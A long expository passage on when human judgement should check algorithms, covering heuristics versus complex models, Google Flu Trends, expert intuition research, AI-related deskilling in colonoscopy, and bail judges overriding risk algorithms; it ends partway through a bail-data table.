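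But the managers in Dargnies and colleagues' study learned about their own record and gave up their own decisions, whereas a designer hears about other people's errors and limits those people's power. Designers might react more strongly to the same figures, because limiting a stranger's authority may not hurt their pride as giving up their own would. The managers also had to either keep the decision or give it away completely. They could not let the algorithm decide and keep a right to override it, which is the arrangement that matters most for oversight.

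Other experiments study people more like those who choose systems, but don't vary what participants know about human error. In *Gender Representation and the Adoption of Hiring Algorithms* (2023), around 400 business managers and executives built and evaluated hiring algorithms. Most of the algorithms would have greatly improved hiring, yet the participants were unlikely to recommend adopting them. Their recommendations depended heavily on how an algorithm would change the number of women hired. So at least some people who could replace human judgement with something more accurate hesitate to.

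Managers may also care what kind of control they have. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment in which letting managers change an algorithm's final rating did not overcome their distrust of it, but letting them change how much weight it gave different parts of customers' feedback made them more willing to use it. The experiment doesn't show which form of control leads to better ratings.

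No known experiment changes how designers view human overseers and then measures the checks they build. Experiments have therefore neither directly supported nor refuted the second of the three claims in the title question, that designers who see overseers as error-prone weaken human checks.

The test suggested earlier, in which designers read different summaries of human performance, would be feasible. Researchers would recruit engineers, product managers and public officials who buy AI systems, and give them all the same system and the same reviewers to plan for. The summaries could use the hypothetical reviewer from earlier, who corrected 15 errors and spoiled 25 correct outputs. One group would read only about the 25 spoiled outputs, another only about the 15 corrections, and a third about both, along with the harm done by each kind of error. Any difference between the groups' designs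 would then come from how the researchers had portrayed the reviewers.

Each designer would then decide whether a reviewer can block an output or only comment on it, how long the reviewer has for each case, what information appears on the screen, and whether an override needs a manager's approval. Designers who read about the spoiled decisions might cut the reviewers' powers, or they might give reviewers more time and better tools, as Bainbridge would have recommended.

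To find out whether the weaker checks were also worse, the researchers would have to build some of the designs and test them with real reviewers on cases with known answers, then run an automatic checker on the same cases for comparison. They could measure how many errors each one corrected, how many correct decisions it made wrong, and how much it cost. About 150 designers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect on a yes-or-no choice, such as whether the reviewer can block an output, if that effect were as large as the one Dargnies and colleagues found.

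## Comparisons of simple rules of thumb with complex models

Designers who think of people as error-prone may have picked up part of that view, directly or indirectly, from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In the 1970s they proposed that people judge uncertain matters using heuristics, or rules of thumb, which often work but also produce predictable errors, or biases. The jacket of Michael Lewis's biography of the pair credits them with a "powerful trend to mistrust human intuition and defer to algorithms". In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, the psychologist Gigerenzer (2018) quotes this line and argues that many of the biases came from researchers' mistakes.

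Gigerenzer's alternative is ecological rationality, which is how well a way of deciding fits the environment where it is used. He agrees with Kahneman and Tversky that people rely on heuristics and make mistakes. But they usually counted a departure from logic or probability theory as an error, while he asks whether the heuristic works where people normally use it. If he is right, researchers used the wrong standard in some of the studies that seem to show people judge badly.

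### A coin problem with two answers

When people are asked whether three tosses of a fair coin are more likely to produce heads, heads, heads (HHH) or heads, heads, tails (HHT), most choose HHT. Kahneman and Tversky considered this a fallacy, because each sequence has a probability of one in eight. They thought people chose HHT because it looks more like what a fair coin would produce.

Gigerenzer, following an analysis by Hahn and Warren, asks whether a person watching four coin tosses is more likely to see HHH or HHT. Of the 16 equally likely sequences, four contain HHT (HHTH, HHTT, HHHT and THHT) but only three contain HHH (HHHH, HHHT and THHH), because HHHH contains it twice. In 20 tosses, the chance of seeing HHHT at least once is about 75%, compared with about 50% for HHHH. Since people normally watch more tosses than the string contains, their intuition that HHHT is more likely than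 HHHH may fit their experience.

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to a different question. With exactly three tosses, the two strings are equally likely, and Gigerenzer accepts that preferring HHT is then a mistake. The coin problem can't show whether someone who gives the same answer to both questions has a finely tuned sense of chance or a crude one that happens to suit one of them.

Gigerenzer has a stronger case in basketball, where the people accused of bias were professionals. In 1985 Gilovich and colleagues studied 26 players who each took 100 shots. Nearly all of them were about as likely to miss as to score after three hits in a row, so the researchers concluded that the "hot hand" was an illusion. Coaches and players refused to believe this, and some behavioural economists took their refusal as a sign of how powerful the illusion was. But in a short series, the share of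 hits after a streak tends to fall below the player's true rate even if streaks have no effect on the next shot. For someone who scores half the time and takes four shots, the average share of hits after two hits in a row is about 42%. Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for this effect and found that a streak raised the players' success rate by 11 percentage points.

The "bias bias" in Gigerenzer's title is the tendency to see systematic bias where there is only random error or no verifiable error. He suggests that it promotes trust in algorithms over human expertise, and gives an example of its use against human decision-makers. After an Alaskan jury awarded $5.3 billion over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, Exxon quietly funded research on the failings of mock jurors, then argued on appeal that jurors were generally unable to do what the law required. Exxon had an obvious motive to believe such evidence,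 so the example can't show that the research changed anyone's mind about juries.

Some errors that look permanent also disappear when people get the facts in a better form. When 160 gynaecologists received the figures as conditional probabilities, only 21% could work out how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have breast cancer. After they learned to turn the probabilities into counts of people, 87% could. As with Chapanis's cockpit levers, changing the conditions removed most of the errors. Suppose that 10 people in 100 have a disease, and a test detects nine of them but also gives a positive result for nine of the 90 healthy people. These counts make it easy to see that half of the positive results are wrong. A reviewer who receives alerts from an AI system needs to make the same calculation.

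The charge of bias bias applies to studies that compare people's answers with a rule of logic or probability, if the researchers chose the wrong rule. But it doesn't apply to the studies in Grove's review of experts and formulas, because those compared clinicians' predictions with what actually happened.

### Why a biased rule can be more accurate

The mathematical case for heuristics rests on a standard result in statistics, which Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) explain in *Homo Heuristicus*:

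expected squared error = bias² + variance + irreducible noise

A prediction method can give different predictions when it is fitted to different samples of data. Bias is the gap between the method's average prediction across samples and the truth. Variance measures how much its predictions scatter around that average. Irreducible noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict. A flexible method can have little bias but high variance because it overfits, meaning that it treats accidents in its sample as patterns.

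Suppose a new clinic receives an average of 52 patients a day, with random daily variation around that average (a variance of 100, or a standard deviation of 10). One manager predicts tomorrow's number from the average of the days so far, which is unbiased. Another always predicts 50, which is two too low on average. Later, the true average starts to rise by five patients a day. One manager now adds the latest daily change to yesterday's figure, which is again unbiased, while the other repeats yesterday's figure, which is five too low on average.

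| Situation | Method | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days of data | Average so far | 0 | 25 | 100 | 125 |
| 4 days of data | Always predict 50 | 4 | 0 | 100 | 104 |
| 100 days of data | Average so far | 0 | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| 100 days of data | Always predict 50 | 4 | 0 | 100 | 104 |
| Rising by 5 a day | Yesterday plus latest change | 0 | 500 | 100 | 600 |
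| Rising by 5 a day | Repeat yesterday | 25 | 100 | 100 | 225 |

An average of n days has a variance of 100/n, so the fixed guess is better until the clinic has 25 days of data. In the changing clinic, the unbiased method doubles yesterday's figure and subtracts the figure from the day before, which gives a variance of 4 × 100 + 100 = 500. Repeating yesterday's figure is better unless the average rises by more than 20 patients a day. If nobody updated the old 100-day average, it would be 40 patients too low after eight days of growth, giving a squared bias of 1,600.

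Gigerenzer and Brighton found the same pattern in London's daily temperatures for 2000. They fitted polynomial curves to samples of 30 days. The more flexible the curve, the more closely it fit the sample, but a fairly simple curve, of degree four, best predicted the temperatures on other days.

Human bias can still be harmful. An official's prejudice against a group of claimants is also a statistical bias, and there is no reason to expect it to reduce variance enough to make up for the harm. People also add variance by treating the same case differently on different days. The formula supports simple rules only when they suit the environment and people apply them consistently.

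### Take-the-best against regression

The heuristic that researchers have tested most thoroughly in this dispute is take-the-best, which predicts which of two things scores higher on some measure. To predict which of two schools has the higher dropout rate, for example, a person would:

1. List the available cues in order of validity, meaning how often each one points to the right answer when it distinguishes between two schools.
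2. Check the best cue, perhaps attendance, and move to the next one only if the schools don't differ on it.
3. Choose the school that the first distinguishing cue points to, and ignore the rest.

Multiple regression gives every cue a weight and adds up the weighted cues. In 1999 Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared it with take-the-best on 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics. They fitted each method to half of the data and tested it on the other half. Regression fitted the first half better, but take-the-best was more accurate on the second, averaged over the 20 sets. Experienced decision theorists had guessed that take-the-best would be 5 to 10 percentage points worse. It used 2.4 cues on average, compared with 7.7 for regression. Behavioral Scientist's *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart* gives a more cautious account, in which take-the-best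 either won or tied depending on the set-up.

Chater and colleagues then compared take-the-best with stronger methods, including a small neural network, on the task of judging which of two cities is larger. Take-the-best performed as well as the other methods when they all learned from up to 40% of the cities, but worse when they learned from more. Brighton later pointed out that the test had included the cities used for training, which favors methods that overfit. When he tested the methods only on new cities, take-the-best was more accurate than the others at every sample size.

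But take-the-best isn't always better. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared it with a version that allows for overlap between cues in two artificial environments. Take-the-best was more accurate in one and less accurate in the other, and the difference was nearly always due to variance. Earlier mathematical work had shown that take-the-best was unbiased in the environment where it did worse, so even an expert might have had what looked like a good reason to choose it there. The rival models in these comparisons are also old, and the data sets were small, which favours simple rules.

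### Last week's figure against Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate the share of visits to US doctors that were for flu-like illness. Google's engineers chose 45 variables from 50 million search queries and trained the model on data from 2003 to 2007. At first its estimates matched the official ones closely, with a correlation of 0.97. In 2009 it failed to predict the swine flu outbreak, because it had been trained on years when flu was common in winter and rare in summer. The engineers expanded it to about 160 variables, and it then overestimated flu visits in 100 of 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. The press reported in February 2013 that it was predicting more than double the official share, according to *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014). Google closed it in 2015, after two more updates.

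*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared Google's estimates with a rule that needs no training and predicts that this week's share of flu visits will equal last week's official figure. The comparison covered every week for which Google's estimates were available, from 18 March 2007 to 9 August 2015. The table shows how far each method was from the official figure on average, in percentage points.

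| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Last week's figure | 0.20 |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.38 |
| The figure from the same time in the previous year | 0.73 |

The official agency later revises its figures, so a forecaster working at the time would have had less accurate ones. With the figures as first released, which exist for most of the weeks, the errors were 0.27 for the simple rule and 0.42 for Google. A two-parameter regression on last week's figure did slightly better than the rule, with an error of 0.24. This is evidence for using recent official data over search data, but it is little reason to prefer a rule of thumb to elementary statistics.

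The comparison also favors the rule because it leaves out how early each prediction is available. The official figure for one week comes out on the Friday of the next, when the week to be predicted is almost over. Google updated its estimate every day, so a hospital could have had a rough idea of the current week several days earlier.

The economist Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, accepts the result but attributes it to adaptability rather than simplicity. If the true average suddenly shifts, both methods miss the shift at first, but the next forecast from last week's figure already includes it. A model tied to the old average keeps making the same error until somebody notices and changes the model. A complex model can also be adaptable, and a simple one, such as a fixed average, may not be. Castle also warns that last week's figure is a hopeless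 guide when an epidemic is growing exponentially, as in the clinic example but with a much steeper rise.

Castle's explanation seems better, because the same-time-last-year rule is as simple as the last-week rule but was far less accurate. In their *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022), Katsikopoulos and colleagues largely accept the point about adaptability, but they see it as part of the wider question of which model suits which situation.

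### Whether the rule needs a person

The flu comparison had no human overseer. The researchers chose a rule and a computer applied it every week. If a health agency had learned that last week's figure was more accurate than Google's model, it could have replaced the model with one line of code, avoiding the lapses of a tired or forgetful person. Katsikopoulos and colleagues recommend a similar approach, "psychological AI", which uses insights into human decision-making to make computers smarter. Fabi and Hagendorff (2022), in *Why we need biased AI*, go further and propose building human cognitive biases into learning algorithms, though they offer arguments and case studies rather than a test.

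People can also lose a simple rule's advantage by applying it inconsistently. Behavioral Scientist describes nine radiologists who judged the same stomach ulcers twice and contradicted themselves about 20% of the time. In another study, a statistical model built from clinical psychologists' judgements was more accurate than most of the psychologists, presumably because it consistently applied the reasoning they used at their best. This suggests that some experts would contribute more by supplying a rule than by overriding its results case by case.

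There is some evidence that experienced people can supply good rules. Managers at an airline and a clothing company treated a past customer as active if the customer had bought something within the last nine months. When Wübben and von Wangenheim tested this rule in 2008, it misclassified 23% of the airline's customers and 17% of the clothing company's, compared with 27% and 25% for a standard statistical model. At an online music retailer, the two methods performed equally well. The managers' rule suited their customers, but again the researchers, not the managers, applied it.

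It is less clear whether people generally choose the right rule. According to *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, people adapt their strategies to the environment and mostly make good use of limited mental resources, but they collect too little information and don't always take full advantage of the environment's structure. The flu figures show how much the choice can matter. An official who replaced Google's estimate with last week's figure would have cut the average error by nearly half, while one who used last year's figure, reasoning that flu is seasonal, would have nearly doubled it. Both could have given a sensible reason for overriding a complex model with a simple rule.

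Google's engineers were in a sense the model's overseers, and their record is not encouraging. They noticed that the model had missed swine flu and intervened, but its average error after the 2009 update was still 0.38 points. By 2013 they were asking whether the model was too simple. Expert forecasters in Austria also seem to have preferred the wrong method during the COVID-19 pandemic. The reply by Katsikopoulos and colleagues cites a study in which a rule based on the steepest recent trend forecast more accurately than the government's advisory team, which used several complex epidemiological models.

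People have the greatest advantage when something has happened that neither the model nor the rule can detect yet. A doctor who read about swine flu in 2009 had information that Google's model did not use. That doctor might have corrected the estimate before the official figures rose, whereas the last-week rule would always have been a week late. This advantage is small if new figures arrive every week. It could be much larger in lending or parole, where outcomes may take years to appear and there is no recent figure to use instead. But slow outcomes also make it hard for people to learn whether their hunches are accurate. Although it otherwise favours algorithms, Behavioral Scientist says that most contests between people and algorithms took place in stable environments, so we can learn little from them about how the two compare when conditions change.

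Simple rules also help an overseer because a person can see why the rule gave its answer. If take-the-best ranks a school as high-risk because of its attendance, a reviewer who knows that the attendance records are wrong has a good reason to reject the answer. Google never published the search terms used in Google Flu Trends, so nobody outside the company could check them. Katsikopoulos and Canellas (2022), in *Decoding human behavior with big data?*, review evidence that complex algorithms do not consistently predict human behaviour more accurately than simple rules, and do worse in some cases, such as elections and bail. They propose that a complex algorithm should have to match a simple rule in both accuracy and transparency before anyone relies on it. The accuracy requirement takes little effort to check and would have exposed Flu Trends' poor predictions early. The transparency requirement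 would sometimes mean giving up a more accurate system for one that people can check, which is worth doing only if their checks correct enough errors to make up for the lost accuracy.

### Whether large models have closed the gap

The bias-variance argument against complex models is weaker than it looked in 2009. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025), which Gigerenzer co-wrote, describes double descent. As a model gains parameters, its prediction error first rises, as the older theory predicts, but can fall again once the model has far more parameters than data points. In one example, where the true pattern is a polynomial of degree three, curves of degree three and degree 1,000 predict well, but one of degree 20 predicts badly. Training seems to steer very large models towards smooth solutions, so they can have both low bias and low variance. Gigerenzer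 and Brighton's temperature example stopped at degree 12, too low to show this second fall.

Low variance doesn't protect a model when the world changes, however, because a model can learn the old pattern perfectly and still be wrong about the new one. Dubova and colleagues leave open how well very large models perform in entirely new settings. Complexity may not be a handicap. Castle points out that a highly complex model won the M4 forecasting competition, although it combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, an older method that gives recent data more weight. In their reply, Katsikopoulos and colleagues agree with other commentators that models trained on many data sets at once might beat simple heuristics in rapidly changing conditions, and call for systematic tests.

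None of these papers tests a recent large model and a simple rule on the same sudden change, so they can't show whether the gap has closed. Google Flu Trends is a poor guide to whether it has, because it combined a fixed set of search variables in a linear formula, while a current AI system can take last week's official figure as an input and read news reports of an outbreak. Such a system could adapt as the simple rule does and also have some of the information that a well-read doctor had in 2009.

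## Studies of experts: when experience can be trusted

A doctor's hunch that an outbreak has begun is worth acting on only if such hunches are usually right. Laboratory experiments often can't show whether they are, because the participants are students, or experts judging written cases with no patient in front of them. Since the 1980s, some psychologists have instead studied experienced people doing their jobs, in a field called naturalistic decision-making. They describe human judgement much more favourably than Kahneman and Tversky did, though partly because of which experts they chose and how they studied them.

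### Interviews with fire commanders

The field grew out of a study for the US Army, which wanted to know how people decide under time pressure. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience about 32 difficult incidents. Each officer first described the whole incident. The interviewers then built a timeline and asked about each point where the officer could have acted differently, including what the officer had noticed and why they chose as they did.

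This produced 156 decision points, most of which took less than a minute. The officers rarely felt that they had decided anything. They compared two or more options at fewer than 12% of these points. At more than 80%, they recognised a familiar type of situation and did what usually works.

Such interviews can uncover knowledge that experts struggle to put into words. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but couldn't at first explain how. Researchers went through particular cases with the nurses and found cues missing from the medical literature, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. One of those researchers and a new colleague later confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital and built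 a training programme around the cues.

The method can't show how often experts are right. Klein and colleagues studied how officers made decisions but did not measure whether those decisions were correct, and they interviewed only officers with at least 12 years' experience. They relied on the officers' memories, sometimes had to suggest the alternatives themselves, and did not formally test whether two researchers would classify the same decision in the same way. Researchers in this field also usually count someone as an expert if that person's colleagues do. An expert by that standard can be better than any novice and still be less accurate than a formula.

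### Recognition-primed decisions

Klein and colleagues used the interviews to build the recognition-primed decision model, which describes how an experienced person can find a workable action without comparing options. In one case that illustrates each step, a commander arrived at a highway overpass where a semi-conscious woman was hanging from the metal supports of a sign. Two of his crew were holding her arms and legs.

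He recognised a familiar kind of rescue, in which the first job is to secure the victim, and thought of the standard harness. He imagined using it, but it fastens from the front and the woman was face down. Turning her over would endanger both her and the crew, and fastening it from behind would strain her back. He then considered a rescue strap, which had the same problem, and he couldn't think of another way to use it that was simple enough to talk his crew through. Finally he thought of the belt that firefighters wear to clip themselves to ladders. It has one buckle and fastens easily from behind, so he told his crew to use it. He reached this decision in less than a minute.

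In the model, recognizing a situation gives a person a goal, cues to watch, an idea of what should happen next and a usual action. If there is time, they imagine carrying out the action, then do it, change it or move on to another. They consider options one at a time and take the first that seems good enough.

In this case the plan was barely good enough. Ladder belts are made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, so the woman slipped through hers and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. His experience quickly gave him a plausible plan, but it also kept him thinking about rescue equipment when a plain rope would have been better.

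Another case is closer to what an overseer of AI has to do. An officer led his men into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire, at the back. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was very hot and strangely quiet. He had no idea what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense", while Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water didn't fit together as they normally do. An overseer who can tell that something doesn't fit can stop a system before anyone has diagnosed the fault. But this is only one story, and officers may be less likely to remember evacuations that turned out to be unnecessary.

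### Routine and adaptive expertise

In 1986 the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished between routine and adaptive expertise. Routine experts are fast and accurate on familiar problems but struggle when the problem changes. Skilled abacus users, for instance, can calculate very quickly without being able to explain why the steps work. Adaptive experts understand why a procedure works, so they can alter it or invent another. Human oversight needs both kinds, but adaptive expertise matters more where engineers have already automated the familiar cases.

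In one incident in the fire study, routine expertise was not enough. A fire at an oil pumping station burned for about a week and was unlike anything the local commanders had fought. They compared options or invented new ones at 12 of 22 decision points, versus 17 of 134 in the other incidents, and eventually brought in consultants. They also had more time and worked in groups, which encourages deliberation, but they did not simply treat the fire as a larger version of an ordinary one.

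Hatano and Inagaki thought that adaptive expertise grows when tasks vary, when people can experiment without being punished for failure, and when those around them value understanding as well as speed. Later research on training supports the second condition. In error management training, learners explore a task with little guidance, and instructors tell them that mistakes are useful. Keith and Frese pooled 24 studies of this method in 2008 and found that it improved performance more than other training did, by about 0.2 standard deviations on tasks like those practised and about 0.8 on tasks that needed a new solution. Many of these studies taught people to use software, so the benefit may not be as large in a cockpit or a hospital.

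In *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, Klein (1995) examined 25 decisions labelled poor and found that the main cause was lack of experience. Late information accounted for a smaller number. In others, people had all the clues they needed but explained each one away. Klein recommends varied training scenarios and reviews that show trainees how they misread the situation, as well as what they did wrong. Reviewers of AI outputs would likewise learn much more from a mistaken approval if they were told which sign they missed.

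### The conditions Kahneman and Klein agreed on

Kahneman's early experience of expert judgement was the opposite of Klein's. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no value, but his sense of understanding each candidate remained just as strong. When he and Klein later compared their views over several years, they expected to disagree and mostly didn't. They concluded that a professional's intuition deserves trust only if two conditions hold:

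1. The environment is regular enough for available cues to predict what will happen.
2. The person has had long practice in it, with prompt and clear feedback.

A regular environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but better play reliably improves their chances. Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition, because there may be no usable cues to learn. Feedback can also mislead, as it did for an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

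A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. Their job title is not enough either, because people can be skilled at one part of a job and not another. A 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau found expertise among test pilots, chess masters and livestock judges, and poor performance among court judges, stockbrokers and clinical psychologists. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud.

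Kahneman and Klein say it is unwarranted to cite formulas' victories over experts as evidence of "cognitive ineptitude", as people often do, because most of the contests involved weak and noisy cues. People are bad at detecting such cues and applying them consistently, and a formula can do both. Algorithms also win in highly predictable settings, such as driving an airport train, where people fail through occasional lapses of attention. Kahneman and Klein still want people to supervise the algorithms and watch for changes in the environment, though they acknowledge that operators become less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge.

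Kahneman's acceptance of this matters because designers often draw on his work. In *Are Cognitive Biases as Important as they Seem for Data Visualization?*, Baigelenov, Shukla and colleagues (2025) reviewed 112 papers on cognitive bias by data visualization researchers. They classed 71 as largely negative about human judgement and none as purely positive. This count exaggerates the imbalance, because papers about bias naturally discuss mistakes and the reviewers counted a paper as positive only if it mentioned no human weaknesses. But they judged only three papers to be balanced, which suggests that few of these researchers ask when human judgement works well.

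### A pilot, a judge and a person approving commands

Airline pilots come closest to meeting both conditions. Aircraft obey stable physical laws, instruments give useful cues, and pilots who handle the controls badly usually find out within seconds. But pilots lack practice with rare faults. Simulators can provide it, but only for faults that somebody has thought of and disclosed. The Lion Air crew could not have practised for MCAS because they did not know it existed.

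A judge setting bail has to predict whether a defendant will miss court or commit another crime, but has neither strong cues nor good feedback to learn from. A criminal record and similar facts are only weak predictors. Feedback is slow and one-sided, because the judge may eventually hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done. Even after 20 years, a judge may have learned very little about prediction. Courts could send judges the outcomes for everyone they released, but that would leave out the people they detained and would not make the cues any stronger. Comparing judges' decisions with an algorithm's in practice requires court records.

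A person who approves commands for an AI coding agent works in an environment that is only partly regular. A command to delete a folder does the same thing every time, but whether that is harmful depends on what is in the folder and whether there is a copy. Each new model may also make different kinds of mistakes, so what the person learned about the old one may no longer apply. Feedback is the condition they most clearly lack. They may approve hundreds of commands a week, but a careless approval usually looks just like a careful one, and the damage from a bad command may appear long afterwards. If they refuse a command, they never see what it would have done. An employer could supply some feedback by mixing known harmful commands into a test environment and immediately telling the person which ones they missed.

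Expertise is therefore a reason to keep a human check only where both conditions hold or can be created. By this test, airlines have good reason to keep pilots and train them for unusual faults. The judge's predictive skill is a weak argument for keeping the judge, although a judge may still be needed to decide how much risk justifies detention. The person approving commands could become an expert at checking them, but hours spent clicking "approve" are not evidence of that expertise.

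### Whether using AI wears the skill away

Skilled overseers may lose their skill. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that operators lose skills they no longer practise, and the most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for marking possible polyps on the screen in late 2021. From then on, the system was on for some days and off for others. The paper compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

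The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This was an observational study, and other things changed besides the use of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors may have been more rushed, but the study did not record how long they spent inspecting each bowel. Even with AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations,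 a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. A loss of unaided skill alone would not obviously explain that, so a change in patients or workload probably contributed.

The fall was also very uneven across the doctors. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the missing detections, while the 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Unusually high rates tend to drop towards the average anyway, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the large falls at the centres that started with the highest rates.

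*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises another objection, that the study's secondary measures did not fall significantly. This objection is weak for the number of adenomas per examination, which fell from an average of 0.54 to 0.43. That drop of about 20% is proportionally similar to the main result, though statistically less certain. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed (0.062 and 0.063). This is more reassuring, but they were too rare for the study to rule out a decline.

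Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest in a published reply, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, that doctors may have moved their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors, in their response to this and other letters, described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for better trials.

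A larger study has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so readers can compare the changes in the table between the two studies, but not the levels.

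| Detection rate (%) | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4 | 25.3 | 22.4 |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, three did better at the end than at the start and three did worse. These results don't fit well with a lasting drop as large as the Polish one, but they don't rule out a smaller one. The less experienced doctors improved while they had AI. Their higher rate afterwards could be due to different patients or chance, and some of them did very few examinations in the last phase.

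Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and not on others, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors still knew how to find adenomas but had got used to looking less hard. That would still be bad for patients on the days without AI, and more unaided practice might not fix it, since those doctors already worked without AI on many days.

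The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues that followed doctors for three years and also found no decline in their performance in examinations without AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. But the study took place at a single centre, its team included developers of the AI system, and doctors may improve over three years for other reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, which searched the clinical literature in 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

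There is more evidence that AI can stop novices from acquiring skills in the first place. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those with AI assistance understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they had used the AI passively, and they weren't significantly faster. Reading and debugging are the skills they would need to check an AI agent's code. Mitchell and colleagues add that experts can over-rely on AI just outside their own field, as when an experienced developer has an agent write in an unfamiliar programming language.

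*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found in a logic-puzzle experiment that people asked for AI help more often when asking cost less, and that those who asked did worse once the help was gone. Weaker players may have asked more often, so this doesn't prove that the help caused the difference. The paper suggests that the effect may depend on how much people keep thinking for themselves while help is available.

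### What practice preserves

Studies of pilots offer some of the best evidence on which skills survive automation. In 2014 Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks. Overseers depend mainly on this second group of skills, which a short spell of hand-flying may not preserve.

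How AI affects people's skills also depends on how it helps them. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* (2026), trainee surgeons practised stitching kidney wounds while an AI system showed them the path an expert's instruments would take, but they made each movement themselves. They outperformed a control group, and continued to do so in three sessions without the guidance. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback that prompted people to notice when they were handing their thinking to a chatbot. The feedback reduced how often they asked for answers and may have helped to preserve learning, but it did not make them better at working alone than people who never had AI.

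Several replies to Budzyń recommend regular sessions with the AI switched off. This is sensible, but none of these colonoscopy studies tested whether such sessions preserve skill, and the Polish doctors' unaided days did not prevent the fall. Van de Sande and colleagues also propose that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately, which would at least show whether the sessions were working. Endoscopy units can do this easily because many already track detection rates. An employer whose staff approve an agent's commands would first have to build a set of test cases with known answers.

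## Records of officials overriding algorithms

Courts and welfare agencies rarely have test cases with known answers, but they record what their staff decided and, often, what happened next. In several places, officials have received an algorithm's advice on thousands of real cases and were free to reject it. Researchers can use these records to test whether people who override an algorithm selectively do better than the algorithm alone, a question that Grove's comparisons of experts with formulas did not settle.

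### Outcomes that nobody sees

A US bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The main risk of release is misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. Courts can record misconduct only for released defendants, so judges' decisions are hard to evaluate and to learn from.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm recommended release or detention in each case, and the judge could ignore the recommendation.

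| Algorithm's advice | What happened | Cases | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Released | 28,208 | 14% |
| Release | Detained | 3,784 | Unknown |
| Detain | Released | 3,142 | 29% |
| Detain | Detained | 2,721 | Unknown |

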